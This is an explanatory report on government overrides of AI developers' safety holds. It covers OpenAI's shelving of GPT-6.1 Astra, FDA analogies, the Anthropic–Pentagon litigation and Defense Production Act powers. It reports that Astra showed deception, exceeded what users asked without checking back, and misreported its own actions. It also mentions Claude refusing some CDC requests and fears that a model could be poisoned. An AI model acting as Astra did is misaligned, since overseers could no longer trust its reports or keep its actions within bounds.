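# Political override of developer safety holds on frontier AI models

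## What a safety hold is and how officials can override one

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before a launch, these companies test whether a new model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it follows instructions and reports truthfully on its own work. If the results are bad enough, the company may withhold the model, or sell it but forbid some uses. Governments want the same models for defense, intelligence work and their economies. A president or a general may therefore want a model that a company has refused to provide, and people disagree sharply about which of them should decide.

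A safety hold is a developer's decision not to release a product, or not to allow certain uses of it, because of its risks. For example, OpenAI cancelled the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026. A release override is an act by officials that makes a product or use available despite a safety hold. If the president had ordered OpenAI to launch Astra anyway, that order would have been a release override. Release authority is the power to make the final decision on whether to release a product. At OpenAI, the chief executive has this power.

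Officials can also do the opposite and issue a blocking order, which stops a release that the developer had approved. For example, they could forbid OpenAI to launch a model that had passed the company's own review. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with customers approved one by one, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). This was only a request, which a company can refuse, at least in principle.

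How far a release can be reversed depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a partner controls. Users send it requests and get answers, and the company can cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. With open weights, the developer publishes the files that make up the trained model, so anyone can copy and run them, and nobody can recall them. An official who demands "release" could mean either of these, or could want a private copy for the government's own machines, which would end the developer's control without making the model public.

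### How a developer decides to hold a model

Most large developers have published a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the protections it will put in place before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, or levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections. Nine also set conditions for halting a deployment. Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA did not, so a hold at one of those companies would be more improvised.

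The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lays out the steps. Staff run automated tests on a new model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, which judges whether the model has reached one of two thresholds. "High" means the model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, for instance by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. "Critical" means it opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The panel then reviews the evidence for those safeguards and can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient.

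The panel only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the go/no-go decision and can do so without the panel. Company leaders also appoint the panel's members, for one-year terms. The board of directors may reverse a decision. A developer's release authority therefore rests with one executive overseen by a board, so officials who want to apply political pressure know whom to contact.

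Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A companion document from May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is meant to satisfy California and European Union law. OpenAI commits in it not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A hold can therefore be a legal obligation, and a federal official who overrides one may be pushing the company toward breaking state law.

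GPT-6.1 Astra shows how little a safety hold depends on a capability rating. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for release, and the model it shelved was a different one.

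The hold came four weeks later, on September 28, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October, and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that it was to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held the model back because it had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that in tests the model could fail to report accurately what it had done.

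These are problems with how a model behaves, while OpenAI's published thresholds mostly measure what a model can do. Under the Preparedness Framework, one way to argue that a model is safe is to show "sufficiently minimal indications" of behavior such as deception, but the framework gives no figure for what counts as minimal. The Frontier Governance Framework calls most of OpenAI's risk tiers for loss of control "exploratory" and describes the finding that a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment". That seems an honest description of the state of the art. Without a defined test, an official who thinks a hold is overcautious cannot point to one the model passed, and the company may have no failed test to cite in defense of the hold.

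OpenAI returned to the episode on November 18 in a post on its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, models must now pass a safety review before employees can use them and another before outside users can. OpenAI said it had delayed some models that did not yet meet its standards, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, and conceded that asking for stronger evidence slows releases. By that date it had already published risk ratings for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so respecting this hold would have delayed an official by weeks, not years. Other holds could last much longer, especially if developers do not know how to fix the fault.

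### How the FDA decides

There are so few AI cases that the obvious place to look for experience is medicine, where politicians have put pressure on safety decisions for decades. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs, vaccines and medical devices companies may sell. A team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and other reviewers examines the data a company submits and recommends a decision. The reviewers work in separate centers for drugs, for vaccines and other biological products, and for devices. Senior staff in the center sign most decisions, and the center's director can overrule the reviewers. The director answers to the FDA commissioner, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent.

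The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the power to approve or refuse a drug to the secretary of health and human services, who ranks above the FDA commissioner. Secretaries delegate that power to the commissioner, who passes it down to the centers, but a secretary can take it back. Kathleen Sebelius did so in 2011, when she overruled the FDA's plan to allow sales of an emergency contraceptive without a prescription to girls of any age. The FDA's scientists thus have release authority by delegation and habit. A superior who overrules them is using a power that the statute already gives, although the decision still has to meet the legal standard of evidence.

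That standard varies with the route to market. For full approval of a new drug, the company must show that it is safe for its intended use and provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that it works. Traditionally the FDA has wanted two such studies, though it can accept one with confirming evidence. The standard for an emergency use authorization (EUA) is much lower. Once the secretary has declared that an emergency justifies such authorizations, the FDA may temporarily allow an unapproved product if it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", if its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and if no adequate approved alternative is available. The word "may" gives the FDA a great deal of discretion, and political pressure tends to affect how the agency uses it.

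Many medical devices take a third route, 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the act. The manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use and any technical differences raise no new kinds of safety question. This often requires no clinical trial. AI developers reason similarly about updates. Under the Preparedness Framework, if OpenAI has already found a model to be below the High threshold, a model derived from it ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think it has become significantly more capable. GPT-6.1 Astra is a reason not to rely too heavily on similarity, because it fell short even though its name suggests it was an update to an existing model.

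### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

The largest difference between medicine and AI is who imposes the hold. In medicine, the regulator usually holds back a product the company wants to sell, so an official who overrides the reviewers gives permission to a willing seller. In AI, the developer imposes the hold and officials want access. Their override has no effect unless the company then does something it does not want to do, such as running the model for new customers, handing over a copy or removing a built-in limit. Medical cases can show how safety judgments made under pressure tend to turn out, but they provide much less evidence about what happens when the party under pressure must also carry out the override.

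The financial incentives also differ, because a drug company profits when officials overrule the reviewers, while a developer that shelves a finished model gives up revenue. That lost revenue is some reason to believe the developer's stated safety concerns, but it is not conclusive. A company short of computing capacity or nervous about bad press could find it convenient to call a delay a safety decision.

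The evidence about AI models is also less settled than the evidence from a drug trial. Researchers running a trial fix an outcome in advance, called an endpoint, such as deaths within 28 days, and compare patients who got the drug with patients who did not. In its governance framework, OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a minimum, because better tools and techniques may later reveal more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks, and notes that experts wrote most AI risk standards for narrower systems. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 Astra hold. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, of the kind other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI wants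 to build them for its training runs, and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Because of this weakness, an official can fairly complain that the company's fears lack proof, and the company can fairly answer that a clean test result proves little. The argument is also harder to settle afterward than one over a doubtful drug that officials push onto the market, where a later trial can show whether the reviewers were right. If officials push out a doubtful model and nothing terrible happens for a year, the developer may have been wrong, or everyone may have been lucky.

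The FDA also approves a drug for the condition and patients stated on its label, and can weigh benefit against harm for those people. A frontier model has no such boundary. Ziosi and colleagues argue that those who decide on a model must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and they judge the methods for anticipating misuse to be immature. A bad drug mostly harms the patients who take it, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model.

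### Forms of override, from persuasion to compulsion

The mildest way to override a hold is to persuade the holder to lift it. Officials can telephone, summon executives to a meeting, or praise a product in public until refusal becomes awkward, as President Trump did in 2020 when he promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a Covid-19 treatment. Persuasion leaves few traces, and the holder can say afterward that the decision was its own. The June 2026 request over GPT-5.6 used persuasion to seek a delay, and nothing would stop an administration from using the same channel to seek a faster release.

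Officials can also apply financial pressure by threatening to stop buying from a developer. They can go further and designate the developer a supply chain risk, which bars it from some or all government systems and contracts. The Pentagon used this kind of pressure in 2026, when Anthropic refused to lift limits on military uses of its Claude models. A developer under such pressure can still legally refuse, but whether it can do so in practice depends on how much of its business is at stake.

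A government can also replace the people who maintain a safety hold. This works well at the FDA, where a president can dismiss the commissioner, a secretary can push out a center director, and the successor inherits the full power to sign approvals. No president can fire OpenAI's head of safety systems, so the method works badly against a private developer. If a future law moved release authority from companies to a regulator, however, a government could override AI safety holds by replacing the regulator's officials.

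Legal compulsion is the strongest form of override. In the United States, the law usually cited for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize defense orders. Whether the act covers a model that the developer has decided not to sell to anyone is contested. A developer would face penalties for ignoring a valid order. If it obeyed, it would have to supply the staff and computers for a release it considered unsafe.

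As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have forced the general release of a model that its developer was withholding, though an order under a classified contract might never become public. No official is known to have pressed OpenAI to launch GPT-6.1 Astra after all. The closest case to a release override so far is the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic, but the military already had the model in that dispute, and the two sides fought over what the military could use it for.

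## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and the relationship was good at first. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The fullest public account of how the relationship broke down is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin based the order mostly on facts that neither side disputed.

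Military users had a looser usage policy than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. They could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target, decides to attack and launches the weapon by itself.

Anthropic's safety hold therefore covered only these two uses, not the whole model, and the restrictions were purely contractual. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy on military systems and could not see what the department did with Claude. Anthropic would probably never have known if a commander had broken the policy. The military's version, Claude Gov, gave users' requests a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitoring could not block anything.

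### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's limits on weapons and surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons and that a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei presented both limits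 as conclusions from how the models behave. Anthropic was in a good position to judge Claude's reliability, but its argument about surveillance rests largely on gaps in the law, where a developer has no special expertise. Its objection was also not only technical, since it told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values.

The department turned its demand into general policy on January 9, 2026. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary (the administration calls him the secretary of war), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Under this policy, a vendor cannot restrict the military's use of its services beyond what the law already does.

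Michael also had practical complaints. He said Anthropic's leaders stated at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. He described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policy, but a military planner would understandably not want to call a supplier during an operation.

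The other complaint concerned a real military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

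### The ultimatum and the orders

By February 2026 both sides were arguing in public. Amodei had published a long essay calling for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies, and Hegseth had said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". They met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

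Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

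Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred any company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including work unrelated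 to defense, but required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months.

Michael dated his four-page risk memorandum March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. Anthropic received notice of it on March 4. That morning Michael also sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

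### Why two courts ruled

Hegseth's determination relied on two statutes that define supply chain risk differently. Each lets him exclude a supplier if he finds in writing that doing so is necessary to reduce that risk and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
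| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions to or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage, add malicious functions to, extract data from or otherwise manipulate an information technology product |
| Advance notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
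| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | A panel upheld the exclusion 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review exclusions under section 4713, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on March 9. On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. But on April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during an active conflict.

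### The San Francisco judgment

Lin ruled in the final judgment that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. In such a case, the company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have acted the same way regardless of the speech.

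The best evidence of motive came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company's risk level had risen partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have led to the same result even if the company had kept quiet. Lin disagreed, because the restrictions had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for secret work. The government had also told the court that it feared hidden changes to the model whatever its contractual rights were, which Lin took as a concession that signing would not have protected Anthropic.

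I find the timing less clear than Lin did.

Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's statement and tied it to the contract term. Lin replied, correctly, that the dispute had already been in the news for weeks. But during those weeks Anthropic was both refusing the term and criticizing the department over the same issue, so the sequence of events cannot establish whether the refusal or the criticism provoked the officials.

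The government has more freedom to respond to speech as a customer, for instance by ending a contract, than as a regulator. Lin held that these measures went well beyond a customer's decision because they barred Anthropic from all federal work and interfered with its private dealings with other companies. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient test.

On due process, Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a security risk and barring it from federal work. A hearing might have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memorandum, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. A new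 version must replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test it first.

The government then changed its argument. In a March 17 declaration, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the department decides when to install a new version, so it had no urgent reason to skip the hearing.

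The designation also failed under section 3252. Lin read the law as aimed at covert sabotage by hostile actors, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the thin administrative record showed that anyone had considered them. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic.

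Lin's judgment protects Anthropic from punishment for its position, but she rejected the company's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under section 4713. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

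The majority considered the model as well as the contract. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and blocks some tasks outright, such as making biological weapons. Katsas noted that such built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin had described one such incident, in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also relied on the dispute over the operation abroad, which it said had left the department unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". Lin had treated both episodes as minor, but the majority considered them reasonable grounds for doubt about a tool that soldiers might depend on.

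Katsas then turned to the wording of the statute. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. Neither meaning implies a bad motive, and the majority said the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." On this reading, Anthropic fits the definition because it controls how Claude behaves and declines to allow some uses, however good its intentions are.

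Anthropic objected that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". This is a fair point, because a military that never updated its models would soon fall behind. Lin answered that the department can test each version before installing it. The majority seems to have trusted testing less. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable". But that worry applies to every frontier model, and the government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

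The majority also rejected the remaining objections. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude. It found any mistake over notice harmless because the department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth denied reconsideration on June 3. A hearing after the exclusion satisfied due process because of the need to act quickly. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

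The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government. It argued that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. It is hard to deny that this is some kind of risk, but the legal question was whether Congress meant this statute to cover it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" more narrowly than the majority. In the statute, the word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. Henderson inferred that it refers to similar acts of subversion by deception, not to a contractor openly stating and enforcing its restrictions. Under the majority's reading, she warned, any contractor willing to enforce a limit that the department finds unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk, and whoever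 replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between compliance and designation.

CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares Henderson's concern about the effect on contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower set of threats. The change from "an adversary" in the older law to "any person" in the newer one gives the majority a good textual argument, but it widens who can pose a risk without settling what they must do to pose it.

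The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Lin also reviewed the president's government-wide order and the ban on private dealings, which went much further than the exclusion before the D.C. Circuit. The courts mainly disagree about why the government acted and whether it could act first and hear Anthropic afterward.

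### What the Pentagon gained

Anthropic never gave up its restrictions on the two uses, and the Pentagon turned to OpenAI, which announced on February 27, within hours of the break, a deal to supply the department. If the department followed its January policy, that contract allows any lawful use. The court record is less clear about the terms. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the department had supposedly agreed on a "safety layer", which he called "safety theater". Amodei was attacking a competitor that had just taken his customer, so the memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI conceded, but it suggests that OpenAI also wanted to be seen to keep some safeguards.

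Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. One business partner replaced Claude with a competing model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. The company estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

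Lin's March injunction interrupted the removal. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* said in April that the administration was reportedly letting government employees and contractors continue to use Claude. But the section 4713 exclusion remained in force, and MeriTalk reported that month that it barred contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic soon after the designation, but the government argued to Lin months later that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. The 180 days in the March removal order would have run out around September 1, and it is unclear how much of Claude the department had removed by then.

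Parts of the government were meanwhile seeking more of Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. According to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying the model around the same time. Lin saw this as further evidence that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

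The September ruling gave the Pentagon more leverage over its contractors. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, although the exclusion covers only work for the department. Hegseth had no legal authority to order companies to cut all ties with Anthropic, but cautious contractors may do so anyway.

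On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the panel gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition still appeared to be pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The section 4713 exclusion stands until the court acts. Even if Anthropic wins completely, the department could still buy AI from another company.

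## Whether US law lets officials force a release

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether the government can use the law to make a developer supply a model on terms it considers unsafe. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026) that no one had ever used the act to compel a company to make a product it deemed unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. The government's case is strongest when it wants a model the company already sells, much weaker when the company would have to retrain the model, and weakest when officials want a withheld model released to the public.

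### How a Defense Production Act order works

The DPA's main powers of compulsion are in Title I. Section 101 lets the president require companies to perform contracts that he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of their other work. Officials do this by giving an order a priority rating. If the Pentagon placed a rated order for access to a hosted model, the developer would have to serve it before other customers. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls this power well established in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) and notes that agencies regularly use it to buy software and IT services.

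The president may also require "acceptance and performance" of priority-rated contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them, so that companies can't avoid the rating by declining the order. Officials would need this power if a developer refused to sell. But the statute allows forced acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority". A developer could argue that this clause only puts defense orders ahead of other customers' orders, and so does not apply to a product that has no customers.

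The second half of section 101 is broader. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government used this power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. According to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, the government has hardly used it since, so courts have had little occasion to define its limits.

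Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. A company may also refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in two years. This exception fits a shelved model that only the developer's employees can use. However, the exceptions apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so an administration determined to get the model could set them aside. The developer would then have to argue from the statute itself.

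Willful disobedience is a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but its executives would presumably take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects a developer to comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. That might work for a hosted model, since the company could cut off access again if it won, but not for an order to publish open weights, because the company could not recall copies that had already been downloaded.

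Developers would find it hard to argue that the Defense Production Act (DPA) does not cover AI at all. In 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required AI companies to report on their training runs and safety tests, although President Trump later revoked the order. Biden relied on Title VII of the act, which lets the government gather information, and requiring a company to file reports is a much smaller demand than requiring it to supply a model.

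### Three demands on a developer

The main dispute is whether the act covers products a company does not already sell. Rozenshtein reports that the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency management agency, FEMA, read the act broadly and hold that it does. Baker replies that a law meant to force companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply should say so clearly, and this one does not. An official's chances of success therefore depend heavily on exactly what he asks for.

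The government could most easily defend a demand for the same model without its contractual limits, which is probably what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. The government would say that Claude is the same product regardless of the contract, and that the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would say that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government, though he agrees with Bullock that neither side is certain to win. The government's case would have been easier because, by Anthropic's own account, the department was already running Claude on systems that Anthropic could not see into or control, so an order would mostly have released the military from a contractual promise.

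A second demand is for the same model with its safeguards switched off. Rozenshtein does not treat this case separately, but his test suggests that the answer depends on where the safeguards are. Some are separate programs that check requests before the model answers them. For example, when a request to Anthropic's Fable 5 triggered a safeguard, the system automatically sent it to another model, Opus 4.8 (Forrest, *When Models are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, 2026). Turning off such a filter leaves the model itself unchanged, so the government could again say that it wants an existing product. Its argument would be stronger if the developer already gave some customers a less restricted version, as Anthropic did by offering Mythos 5 to selected organizations.

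Other safeguards come from training, and the company would have to train the model further to remove them. This third demand looks much more like an order for a new product. The government has one good textual argument, which is that the DPA's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. In response, a developer could cite the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, saying that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government would be in a stronger position under the DPA, because the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that does not itself authorize compelled production. Rozenshtein still doubts that courts would readily stretch the DPA to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

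A finished model that its developer has withheld does not fit neatly into any of these categories. GPT-6.1 Astra already existed when OpenAI shelved it, so supplying it would not have required retraining, but OpenAI had never sold it. The Pentagon could at least cite a contract and a defense purpose if it wanted its own access, while officials ordering a ChatGPT launch could cite neither.

Section 101 also bars the president from using its powers to control the general distribution of a material to civilians unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defense. He must also find that he cannot meet defense needs any other way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition on Title I generally, but the statute ties them to civilian distribution.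 Officials could answer that a hosted model is a service, not a material. They would still have to explain how giving it to the public promotes national defense, and I cannot think of a convincing explanation for an ordinary commercial launch.

### What Congress has changed

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has lately renewed it for only months at a time. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress revived it until January 30, 2026, then extended it to September 30 in that December's annual defense act (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap funding act, which became law on September 2 according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, moved the deadline to December 11. Its DPA clause changes only the date and does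 not mention AI (Congressional Record, 2026). As of early December 2026, the powers are in force but due to expire within days.

In March 2026, in direct response to the Anthropic dispute, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, tried to amend the DPA to stop agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm Americans. The House Financial Services Committee rejected the amendment 16–25 (Nextgov, *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*, 2026). Because the amendment dealt with retaliation, it would have helped a developer more against a supply chain risk designation than against a compulsory order.

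The same committee voted 41–0 in April for a broader bill, the DPA Modernization Act. It would renew the DPA until September 2031 and let the president use Title I priority powers only in response to a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would be less of a restraint than it sounds, since presidents declare national emergencies often and on their own authority. The bill's main provision on AI would only create a subcommittee to assess how AI and other new technologies affect defense supply chains, according to Legis1.

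The House has also put a renewal through 2031 into its annual defense bill, which passed 216–212 (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*). Because the law needs repeated renewal, Congress has some leverage over how presidents use it. In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the law against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind a strong DPA (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026).

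### Constitutional objections

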